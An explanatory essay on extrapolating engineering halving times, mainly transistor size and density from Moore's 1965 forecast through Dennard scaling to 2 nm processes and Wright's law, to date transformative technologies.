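# Halving times in engineering and what they can say about when transformative technology will arrive

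## How a halving time becomes a forecast date

Some measures in engineering improve at a nearly steady percentage rate for decades. The area a transistor occupies on a chip has halved many times since the 1960s, and the cost of a solar module has fallen similarly. The halving time of such a quantity is the time it takes to fall by half. For a quantity that grows, the doubling time is the time it takes to double. Forecasters use these figures to put dates on technologies that nobody has built yet. They choose a threshold, count the halvings between the present value and the threshold, and multiply by the halving time.

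Forecasters have mostly wanted dates for very large changes, such as machines that assemble products atom by atom, or AI that can do most human work. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". By the same test, a transformative technology of any kind is one that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare without spreading through the economy. Electricity spread through the economy and changed daily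 life, but did not by itself alter civilisation as the industrial revolution had. A forecaster who doesn't say which of these levels of change a date refers to can later count almost any outcome as a success.

People extrapolate trends partly because the alternatives are poor. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* says that experts do badly when asked directly for future costs, especially of young technologies. It cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production, forecast energy costs better than experts did. People also want forecasts for practical reasons. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, name engineers, policymakers and private investors as the audience for such forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told a committee of the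 US Congress that he began plotting trends, at first for his own use, because most inventions fail because of bad timing (Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*).

Sometimes the method works very well. Kevin Kelly gives an example in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. In 1953 a US Air Force research office plotted the speed records of flying machines since the Wright brothers, and the curve pointed to orbital speed within four years. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. This is only one case, though, and people remember it because the forecast was right.

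### The formula

Let N₀ be the value of the quantity today and T its halving time in years. If T stays constant, the value after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(−t/T)

After one halving time half of the original value remains, after two a quarter, after ten about a thousandth. To find when the quantity reaches a threshold, set N(t) equal to the threshold value and rearrange, which gives 2^(t/T) = current value / threshold value. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

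t = T · log₂(current value / threshold value)

The logarithm is the number of halvings, and multiplying it by T converts it into years. For a quantity that grows, the exponent is positive and the ratio is inverted, with the threshold value in the numerator.

*The Physics of Information* (Bais and Farmer, 2007) applies this reasoning to computer chips. IBM had announced circuitry on a scale of 30 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Bais and Farmer wrote that a square with sides of that length contains about 1,000 atoms and that circuitry halves in size every two years, so components would be as small as single atoms within about 20 years. Going from 1,000 atoms (close to 2¹⁰) to one takes about ten halvings, which at two years each take 20 years.

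Their count of atoms looks too low. Ward, Schmucker and colleagues (2020), in *Atomic Precision Advanced Manufacturing for Digital Electronics*, equate 10 nm with 30 silicon atoms. On that figure the square is 90 atoms wide and contains about 8,100 atoms. Reaching one atom then takes 13 halvings, or 26 years, which moves the date from about 2027 to about 2033. An eightfold error in the starting ratio shifts the date by only six years, because each factor of two changes the wait by one halving time. An error in the halving time matters far more because it multiplies the whole wait. If the halving time is three years instead of two, the 26 years become 39.

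### Two readings of "area of feasible engineering"

The formula requires a quantity with a unit, and general discussions of technical progress often don't give one. For example, "area of feasible engineering" is not a standard measure and can be read in two ways.

Read literally, the area of engineering control is the smallest area in which engineers can make a working part. It is measured in square nanometres, and it halves. Read figuratively, with "area" meaning a field or territory, it is the range of things engineers can build, which people say doubles. The textbook brief *Micro- and Nanotechnology* (2015) describes engineering control in something like this wider sense. In its account, early tools were tens of centimetres long, and people then learned to build ever smaller and ever larger objects, up to the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Kurzweil was also closer to the figurative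 reading when he told Congress that information technologies generally double "in capability" every year.

The range of things that engineers can build has no agreed unit. One could measure it by the number of designs, the number of materials, or the span between the smallest and largest objects, and there is no reason to expect these measures to double at the same pace. Shrinking the smallest part also does not by itself widen the range. A chip factory that halves the area of its transistors can fit twice as many on the same chip, but this does not enable it to make an enzyme or a gearbox. A halving time for the smallest part therefore gives no doubling time for the range of buildable things, and a forecast that uses one to predict the other needs a separate argument connecting them.

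A forecast also needs a test for "feasible". The chip industry set a strict one in its joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) counted a generation of chips as in production once a factory shipped more than 10,000 units a month, with a second company starting within three months. Laboratories reach a given circuit size before factories do. In the case that Bais and Farmer describe, IBM announced its 30 nm circuitry while commercial processors were still at 60 nm. Halving the width cuts the area to a quarter, which is two halvings, so using factory production as the test instead of a laboratory demonstration made the date about four years later.

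### Why a length halves more slowly than an area

A length takes twice as long to halve as the corresponding area, because halving the side of a square cuts its area to a quarter, which is two halvings. If a length has halving time T, it follows L₀ · 2^(−t/T). Its square follows L₀² · 2^(−2t/T), which has a halving time of T/2.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) defined a "technology node", one generation of manufacturing, as a reduction of the feature size to about 0.7 times its previous value. Feature size is the width of the smallest line or gap that a process can make reliably. Since 0.7 squared is about one half, the area of a feature halves with every node and its width halves every two nodes. In the roadmap's formula, the yearly change in width is (0.5)^(1/(2T)) − 1, where T is the number of years per node. Width therefore falls 15.9% a year if a node takes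 two years, and 10.9% if it takes three.

Some published figures measure width and others measure area, so a reader has to convert between them. The mailing-list post *Moore's Law over 20 years* converted a projection in which feature size fell from 180 to 25 nm over 18 years. The width shrinks by a factor of 7.2 and the area by a factor of 52. That is about six doublings of density, or one every three years, half the pace that people usually quoted. Width halves fewer than three times in the same projection, taking more than six years each time. Kurzweil gave his own rate as shrinkage by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, which means that area halves about every two years and width about every four.

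### A worked example

Intel's 4004, launched in 1971, was the first general-purpose programmable processor on the market. Intel says its circuit lines were 10 micrometres (10,000 nm) wide, and the Computer History Museum gives the same figure as the minimum line width. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a part of that width will have shrunk to the scale of an atom, about 0.2 nm.

The width must fall by a factor of 50,000, and the area by the square of that, 2.5 billion. The base-2 logarithm of 2.5 billion is 31.2, so getting from the 4004 to the atom takes about 31 halvings of area. If each halving takes two years, they take 62 years in total and end in about 2033, while at three years each they take 94 years and end in about 2065.

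Using width gives the same answer if the halving time is doubled to four years, because 15.6 halvings at four years each also take 62 years. Counting halvings of width but keeping the two-year halving time for area would give 2002.

| Width chosen as the threshold | Halvings of area from 1971 | Date at two years each | Date at three years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nm | 26.6 | 2024 | 2051 |
| 0.33 nm (one silicon atom, by Ward and colleagues' figure) | 29.7 | 2030 | 2060 |
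| 0.2 nm | 31.2 | 2033 | 2065 |

Changing the assumed width of "atomic" by a factor of five moves the date forecast from a two-year cycle by nine years. Assuming a three-year cycle instead moves it by about thirty years. Neither cycle length is unusual. In 2003, ITRS had production data that showed a two-year cycle, but by consensus it projected a three-year cycle through 2018.

Published dates vary just as widely. In 2000, *NMR Quantum Computation* cited an estimate that transistors would reach the atomic scale, the ultimate limit for chips, by about 2012. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Attotechnology*, Bradbury (2001) estimated 2030 to 2035 from Intel's and AMD's plans, then changed the date to about 2029 within a day because AMD had published a new timeline. *Investigating how to simulate lattice gauge theories on a quantum computer* (2023) reproduces a chart in which feature size reaches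 atomic dimensions between 2040 and 2050.

### What the date depends on

The arithmetic is sound, so any weakness lies in the inputs or in what the forecaster concludes from the result. The date holds only if the measure tracks the capability that matters, the curve is exponential, its causes persist, progress reaches the threshold before it hits a limit, and reaching the threshold is enough to produce the technology. A change of pace moves the date, but if progress stops short of the threshold, or if reaching it doesn't produce the technology, the calculation no longer gives a date.

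Even for chips, forecasters have to choose which width to measure. The 2003 ITRS tables give several for that year's leading products: 120 nm for half the spacing of the metal lines in a processor, 100 nm for the same measure in memory chips, and 45 nm for the finished gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current. The largest and smallest of these differ by nearly three halvings of area. EDACafe (2020) recounts how companies, under marketing pressure, later changed the basis for their size labels from the spacing of metal lines to an average of spacing and gate length, then to gate length alone, and finally used labels that matched no measurement. Extrapolating those last labels therefore doesn't forecast a physical size.

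A trend is exponential if its halving time is constant, but past data cannot guarantee that the halving time will stay constant. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* notes that Gordon Moore, after whom the best-known of these trends is named, put the doubling time for transistor counts at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Some curves that look exponential early on are logistic, meaning they are S-shaped and level off at a ceiling.

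The pace also depends on causes that can stop. Moore said that his law "is really about economics", and the engineer Carver Mead, who named it, said that it is about what people believe is possible and will therefore put energy into. The Technium quotes both men but disagrees with them, because several such curves began before anyone had noticed them. The dispute affects how long a forecaster can expect the curve to continue. If companies keep to the curve because they use a shared schedule to predict what their rivals will do, it will last as long as they can afford to keep to that schedule.

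The formula does not account for physical limits. Bradbury extended the same trend past the atom and got a date of about 2145 for engineering at the scale of an attometre, which is a billionth of a nanometre and less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Atoms are an obvious stopping point, and John Randall of Zyvex Labs argues in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) that matter being made of discrete atoms limits the whole trend towards finer manufacturing. A working part may fail before it gets that small. As a transistor approaches atomic dimensions, electrons tunnel through the barrier meant to stop them, and *Investigating how to simulate lattice gauge theories on a quantum computer* concludes that such a device can no longer control its current. Line widths might therefore reach the threshold in 2033 without useful transistors ever getting that small.

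Forecasters most often leave unstated the last premise, that the technology will arrive once the trend reaches the threshold. Being able to make a line one atom wide doesn't mean being able to make a machine that builds things out of atoms. Ward and colleagues already work at the atomic limit because they don't require their method to scale up to mass manufacture. In computing, the gap between reaching a threshold and having the technology has been even wider. Karnofsky thought that by 2016 affordable computers might already have matched the processing power of a human brain, a threshold that several forecasters had tried to date, but that this had very limited relevance to predicting what AI could do.

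Reaching the threshold may not be necessary either. Karnofsky expected many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require reproducing most of what a brain does. A technology can therefore arrive well before the date calculated by counting halvings.

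## Transistor size and density since 1965

Most forecasts that count halvings base their rate on the transistor, the electrical switch from which engineers build computer chips. People usually give that rate as a doubling every two years and call it Moore's law. Moore first gave a different rate for a different quantity, and people have since used his name for trends in density, cost, speed and energy use.

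### The forecast of 1965

Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He argued that integrated circuits, which carry many components on one piece of silicon, would become the cheap way to make electronics. His argument was based on the cost per component. Every chip needs a package and a piece of silicon, however few components it carries, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each one. But each added component is another chance of a defect, and eventually so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip.

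In 1965, Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He expected these chips to carry about 1,000 components by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, which means halving every 18 months. With the tolerances already in use, transistors could sit two thousandths of an inch (about 51 micrometres) apart, so 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch.

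Moore had very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real points on Moore's graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components made between 1962 and 1965, plus a single transistor from 1959 (Brooks, in *The End of Moore’s Law*). Moore (2006), in *Moore’s Law at 40*, recalled simply extending the line for another decade, from about sixty components to about sixty thousand.

Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade was nearly right. Intel's most advanced memory chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003). Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) quotes Moore as saying there had been nine doublings instead of ten. The error was a factor of two, or one year at the predicted rate, which is small after a five-hundredfold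 increase. The result depends on counting all components. Only 16,000 of the 32,000 were transistors, and later versions of the law count only transistors, so their counts are not continuous with the original ones.

### Where the doublings came from

In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, examined what had produced the curve. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 gives 16 doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split this increase into three factors. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines and spaces had raised density about 32 times, which together give a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had cut area that held no working components.

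The three factors multiply, so their doublings add up:

| Source of the gain, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverer design | about 100 | 6.7 | 2.4 years |
| All three | 65,000 | 16 | 1 year |

Smaller features accounted for less than a third of the doublings, so the area of a feature took about three times as long to halve as the one-year doubling time would suggest.

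The split also let Moore forecast each part separately. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer. But he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips already packed their components almost as tightly as geometry allowed. Without further gains from cleverness, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

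Moore correctly predicted a slowdown, but it came sooner than he expected. Intel was developing three denser memories of the same type, charge-coupled devices, so he projected that the old rate would continue for another five years. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Alpha particles from the packaging turned out to erase bits in these memories, Intel dropped them after the first product, and the rate slowed immediately. On the old trend, a 64-kilobit memory chip was due in 1976, but according to Semiconductor Digest none was on sale until 1979. After that, finer features and larger chips contributed somewhat more than Moore had expected, and transistor counts doubled about every 18 months through the 1980s and early 1990s.

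The cost of a transistor fell as density rose because the price of finished silicon per unit area hardly changed. Moore estimated that it had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. If the price of an area stays constant, doubling the number of transistors on it halves the price of each. By the mid-2000s the average transistor cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar.

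### Dennard scaling

A team at IBM worked out how to pack more transistors into the same area without concentrating more heat there. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, the power per unit of area stays constant. Engineers now call this rule Dennard scaling.

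In the usual type of transistor, a thin insulator separates a gate from a silicon channel, and current flows along the channel once the gate voltage passes a threshold. The scaling factor is denoted κ.

1. Divide every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide every voltage by κ too. The electric field is voltage over distance, so it doesn't change, and charges cross a shorter channel at the same speed as before. The recipe also multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ, so that the electrically depleted regions around the channel shrink in proportion.
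2. The current falls to 1/κ of its old value.
3. Capacitance, the charge a part holds per volt, is proportional to area over thickness. Area falls to 1/κ² and thickness to 1/κ, so capacitance falls to 1/κ.
4. The switching delay is voltage times capacitance divided by current. That is (1/κ)(1/κ)/(1/κ), or 1/κ, so the circuit runs κ times faster.
5. Power is voltage times current, which gives 1/κ² per circuit. The circuit's area has also fallen to 1/κ², so power per unit of area is the same as before.

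The team tested the rule with κ = 5 by building transistors with gate insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick and comparing their curves of current against voltage. When they reduced the current and voltage scales for the smaller device fivefold, the two sets of curves nearly matched. The main difference they measured was that charges moved about ten percent less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

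The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) makes the same calculation for energy. Each switching event uses energy in proportion to capacitance times voltage squared, which falls to 1/κ³ of its previous value. A given area holds κ² times as many switches, each working κ times as often, so power per unit area changes by a factor of κ² · κ · (1/κ³) = 1 and stays constant.

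A typical generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4, and *The Future of Microprocessors* takes a generation to be two years. A single rate of shrinkage then produces several different halving times:

| Quantity | Change per generation | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Length, voltage, switching delay | 1/κ, about 0.7 | 4 years |
| Area and power of one circuit | 1/κ², about 0.5 | 2 years |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³, about 0.35 | 1.3 years |
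| Power per unit of area | 1 | constant |

So even while every part of the rule held, chip technology had halving times ranging from 16 months to four years, depending on the quantity measured. The same article calls this scaling "almost too good to be true".

### Leakage and the end of the free gains

In their 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out the flaw. A transistor below its threshold does not switch off completely. Its current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on size. They noted that cooling the device would restore the scaling but disrupt other parts of the scaling rules, and that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the problem.

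Leakage didn't matter while threshold voltages were high. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimated that cutting leakage a hundredfold takes about 160 millivolts of extra threshold voltage, or 80 millivolts for each factor of ten. By that figure, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts multiplies each transistor's leakage about 300 times, on a chip that also has twice as many transistors. Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. Lowering the supply voltage alone saves energy but makes the transistor slower, so supply voltages stopped falling much as well. Horowitz and colleagues date this to the 130 nm generation. They also found that in the most efficient design, leakage power is about 30% of switching power, because a slightly lower threshold makes the transistors faster.

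The formula for power implies that if voltage stays constant while everything else scales, power per unit of area grows by a factor of κ² · (1/κ) · κ = κ², so it doubles with every generation. Holding the clock speed constant as well reduces the growth to a factor of κ, or about 40% per generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar later reworked the scaling rules for chips with a constant supply voltage and a limit on leakage.

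In practice, the power density of processors had never stayed constant. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts, to match other chips in the same machines, until features were down to about half a micrometre. Horowitz and colleagues found that voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 commercial processors, gives a slower decline, with voltage following only the square root of feature size. Designers also raised clock speeds much faster than transistors sped up, by cutting each instruction into more and shorter steps. Intel's 80386 of 1985 used two steps, and a late Pentium 4 used more than thirty. Faster transistors alone would have brought processors to only about 500 megahertz. Power density rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005. The chips would have run even hotter if designers had not found about eightfold savings elsewhere,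 for example by stopping the clock in idle circuits.

By about 2005 chips could not tolerate any more heat. Clock speeds had hardly risen since around 2000. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic. Each earlier generation got 2.8 times as many switching events from a unit of energy, so a chip with twice the transistors could also run 1.4 times faster on the same power. Later the gain per generation was only 2 times, just enough to run twice the transistors at the same speed. Manufacturers held clock speeds steady and used the extra transistors for more processor cores, which help only when software can divide its work among them.

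*The Future of Microprocessors* assumed that each new generation would cut voltage by 5% and capacitance by 25%. Energy per switching event then falls by about a third per generation, compared with about two thirds under Dennard scaling, and its halving time rises from 1.3 years to about 3.5. The paper estimated that a desktop chip on a 65-watt budget, which could carry 50 million logic transistors in 2008, could carry about 150 million in 2018, although the total number that fitted on the chip would grow far more. Arranged as six large cores, these logic transistors would do six times the work of one 2008 core, and as thirty small cores about thirteen times, whereas the industry was used to a thirtyfold gain per decade.

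Transistors kept getting faster, and better design still improved single cores. Measured performance can also rise without better hardware. *CPU DB* reports that scores on one standard test program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because programmers improved the compilers that translate the code.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that decades of growing transistor counts would have been impossible without Dennard's rules, since the chips would have melted. That is fair for the years up to 2005. Counts have kept rising in the twenty years since, but chipmakers have had to keep clock speeds nearly constant.

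### What "3 nanometre" measures

Process names no longer match any measurement on the chip. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, they finally stopped matching at around the 22 and 28 nm generations. Intel's "10 nm" process is about as dense as the "7 nm" processes of TSMC and Samsung. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which succeeded the ITRS, states that its physical dimensions should be read independently of manufacturers' process names.

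Two distances describe a process better: the gate pitch, from one transistor gate to the next, and the metal pitch, from one of the finest wires to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists both for Intel's recent processes. The last of these, 18A, is named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm.

| Intel process | Gate pitch | Finest metal pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 54 or 60 nm | 40 nm |
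| Intel 4 | 50 nm | 30 nm |
| Intel 3 | 50 nm | 30 nm |
| Intel 18A | 50 nm | 32 nm |

Between Intel 4 and 18A, the gates came no closer together and the finest wires moved slightly apart. Intel puts the density gain from Intel 3 to 18A at a little over 30%, according to *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (van Gerven, 2025). If the names were literal sizes of 3 and 1.8 nanometers, density would have risen 2.8 times. The gain came from a redesigned transistor whose gate surrounds the channel, from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, and from designing circuits and process together. Moore called this kind of improvement cleverness, and he expected it to run out soon after 1975.

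Density also depends on which circuit one measures. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* calculates it for Intel's 10 nm process. A simple logic gate with four transistors is 272 nm high and three gate pitches (162 nm) wide, giving 91 million transistors per square millimetre. A more complex circuit reaches 121 million, and combining the two gives about 103 million, close to the 100.8 million that Intel reported. At that density, each transistor takes up a square about 100 nm on a side, although the process is called "10 nm". Intel 7, a descendant of the same process, reaches only 60.5 million in its fastest cells, and Intel 4 doubled that to 123.4 million, by the estimate in WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*. Comparing one company's dense cells with another's fast ones can therefore introduce an error of most of a doubling.

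### The newest processes and the real halving time

TSMC began volume production of its "2 nm" process, N2, in late 2025. By July 2026 it was making N2 chips in high volume, Intel's 18A had entered manufacturing, and between 50 and 60% of Samsung's SF2 chips worked, according to TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026). TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and analyses them, had earlier estimated the densities of all three from what the companies disclosed, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives its figures:

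| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area per transistor | Side of that square |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 313 | 3,200 nm² | 57 nm |
| Intel 18A | 238 | 4,200 nm² | 65 nm |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 | 4,300 nm² | 66 nm |

These are densities for the tightest logic cells. A finished chip also contains memory, analogue circuits and looser logic, and averages less.

Real dimensions give a halving time for the whole period. Intel's 4004 had lines 10,000 nm wide in 1971. The finest wires of 18A have a pitch of 32 nm, so a line is 16 nm wide if wire and gap are equally wide. Width has fallen by a factor of 625, so area has fallen by a factor of about 390,000, or 18.6 halvings in 54 years. That is one halving every 2.9 years. Moore's 1965 figures give a similar result. A transistor then needed a square 51 micrometres on a side, and one in N2 needs a square 57 nm on a side, so area has halved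 19.6 times in 60 years, or once every 3.1 years. Both results are close to the 3.2 years that Moore's split gives for finer lines between 1959 and 1975.

Going by the process names instead, area halved 24.9 times between "10 micrometres" and "1.8 nanometres", or once every 2.2 years. So most of the apparent support for a two-year halving of area since 1971 comes from the names. At the real rate, the 31 halvings from the 4004 to a line 0.2 nm wide would end in about 2062, instead of the 2033 implied by a two-year halving.

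Even the 2062 date depends on the average pace continuing, and recent steps have been much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* gives TSMC's figures, which put N2 at 1.15 times the density of the process before it for a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits. A follow-up due in the second half of 2026 is 1.07 to 1.10 times as dense as N2. At 15% a step, doubling the density takes five steps.

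Shrinking has slowed most for memory. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, are no smaller in TSMC's N3E process than in the older N5, which went into production in 2020. They occupy roughly 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in Intel's 18A. TSMC's N2 reduces this to 0.0175 square micrometres, a decrease of one sixth in about five years. At that rate, the area of a memory cell would halve about every twenty years.

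### Is Moore's law dead?

Set side by side, the trends that people call Moore's law have had different paces and have slowed at different times.

| Trend | Earlier pace | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | Doubled every 2 years from 1971 | Still rising |
| Area, from real line widths | Halved every 2.9 years on average from 1971 | Intel's pitches flat since Intel 4 |
| Clock speed | Doubled about once a generation until around 2000 | Almost flat |
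| Energy per switching event | Halved every 1.3 years under ideal scaling | Halving time of about 3.5 years in the 2011 projection |
| Price per transistor | Fell in step with density | Depends on whether density rises faster than the cost of silicon |

The case that the law continues rests mainly on the first row. Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, traces the growth from 2,300 transistors in the 4004 to 54 billion in Nvidia's A100, an AI processor. That is 24.5 doublings in about fifty years, or almost exactly one every two years. Rupp, who compiles processor data independently of the manufacturers, also found in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that counts were still growing exponentially, with 19 billion transistors in AMD's Epyc, though he lacked data from Intel, which no longer publishes its counts. Energy efficiency has also kept improving. *Trends in Computing*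 (2020) gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years for computations per joule. Manufacturers are still planning new generations. TSMC added three processes, A13, A12 and N2U, to its roadmap in 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026, By The Numbers* (2026).

The transistor count is good evidence of what people can buy, but weaker evidence of how much engineers can shrink transistors. Finer lines account for only about 18 of the 24.5 doublings, and larger chips and tighter design account for the rest. Rupp counts the Epyc as one processor, but it contains four separate pieces of silicon in a single package. A company can keep the transistor count on trend for some time by using more silicon, but customers pay for the extra area.

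Brooks, by contrast, says the law is over after fifty years, and he credits the long run to digital circuits only having to tell yes from no. He compares this to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer is still clear when the pile is halved, so engineers could keep halving it until a single grain was left. The analogy explains well why chips improved for so long while batteries and engines did not, but it overstates how close transistors are to the limit today, at least in area. At 30 silicon atoms to 10 nm, one N2 transistor occupies a square about 170 atoms wide. Some layers inside the transistor are only a few atoms thick, and the voltage can't fall much further, but the area can still shrink.

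The manufacturers' own figures are better evidence for his conclusion. Under Dennard scaling, a new generation brought twice the density and 40% more speed at the same power per unit of area. N2 brings 15% more density and 10 to 15% more speed at the same power. Intel's improved version of 18A keeps the gate pitch at 50 nm and is about 9% faster at the same power, according to VLSI Symposium (2026).

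Moore's original definition was about cost, and the recent record looks worst by that measure. The price of a transistor is the price of an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. While the price per area stayed constant, every increase in density made transistors cheaper. A process that is 15% denser lowers the price per transistor only if finished silicon costs less than 15% more, and manufacturing costs per area have been rising. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* describes how TSMC's first 3 nm process needed several passes of expensive extreme-ultraviolet lithography to print a single layer. For the cheaper N3E version, TSMC went back to one pass on some layers and gave up part of the density it had gained. Moore had predicted in 1965 that the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest would keep rising, but TSMC lowered the cost with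 N3E by reducing density.

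## What keeps a halving time steady

Since 1971 the area of a chip's finest lines has halved about every 2.9 years on average, even though engineers have replaced most of their materials and methods. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes that whatever set the pace will continue to set it. Researchers have attributed the pace of such trends to experience in production, growing research effort, shared schedules and the structure of the designs. These explanations matter for forecasts because each implies a different reason the pace might change.

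### Experience in production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the cost of building a given aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to other products:

c = aX^(−w)

Here c is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units made so far (cumulative production), a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls as X grows. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value of this factor. At that value, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th, and w is about 0.32.

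Time doesn't appear in the law, so it gives a constant halving time only if cumulative production grows exponentially. Let X = X₀e^(gt), and let c₀ be today's cost. Substituting gives c = c₀e^(−wgt), which reaches half of c₀ when wgt = ln 2. The halving time is therefore

T = ln 2 / (wg)

The rate g is continuous, so growth of 30% a year means g = ln 1.3, or 0.26, and growth of 10% means g = ln 1.1, or 0.095. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost halves in about 8 years at 30% growth and in about 23 years at 10%. The halving time nearly triples because the market is growing more slowly, even though engineers learn just as much from each doubling.

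If yearly output stops growing, the halving time keeps getting longer. At this learning rate, halving the cost takes 8.6 times as much cumulative production. A factory that has made the same number of units every year for ten years would need another 76 years to halve its cost, and 655 more to halve it again.

One explanation for the shape of Wright's law is that some problems come up much more rarely than others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives learning curves from how often a learner meets each kind of situation and how reliably the learner masters it. If there is a long tail of rare situations, improvement follows a power law like Wright's, because some unfamiliar problem always remains. If the situations are all alike, improvement is exponential in the number of repetitions.

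It is hard to show that experience causes the fall in cost. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production typically grows exponentially at a fairly steady rate. Its logarithm then rises in nearly a straight line over time, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether costs depend on production or on the date. They also cite technologies that improved considerably before anyone had produced much of them, which is evidence against experience being the only cause.

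Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe a model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how this can make experience appear to cut costs when it doesn't. Suppose experience has no effect and costs fall 5% a year for outside reasons. Suppose also that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and that demand would grow 10% a year at a constant price. Production then grows 15% a year while costs fall 5%. Fitting Wright's law to these figures still gives w = 0.33, or a cost cut of about 20% per doubling, which is the typical value.

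The Second World War was close to an experiment on this question. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price. Production then levelled off and fell, so it no longer rose with time. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car continued to fall.

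Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated the effect of experience and a steady time trend together:

| Wartime data | Cost cut per doubling of experience | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

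They concluded that experience and the passage of time each explain roughly half of the decline, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. The split is rough because they had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and under other plausible estimates the time trend's share could reach about 70%. When they allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared.

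It is also unclear what "experience" stands for in these figures. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* uses records of wartime aircraft production and finds that government orders raised productivity mainly in plants already short of capacity. Managers there may have improved their methods because they had no other way to meet the orders. Cumulative production rises in such plants too, so a fit of Wright's law would attribute the improvement to experience.

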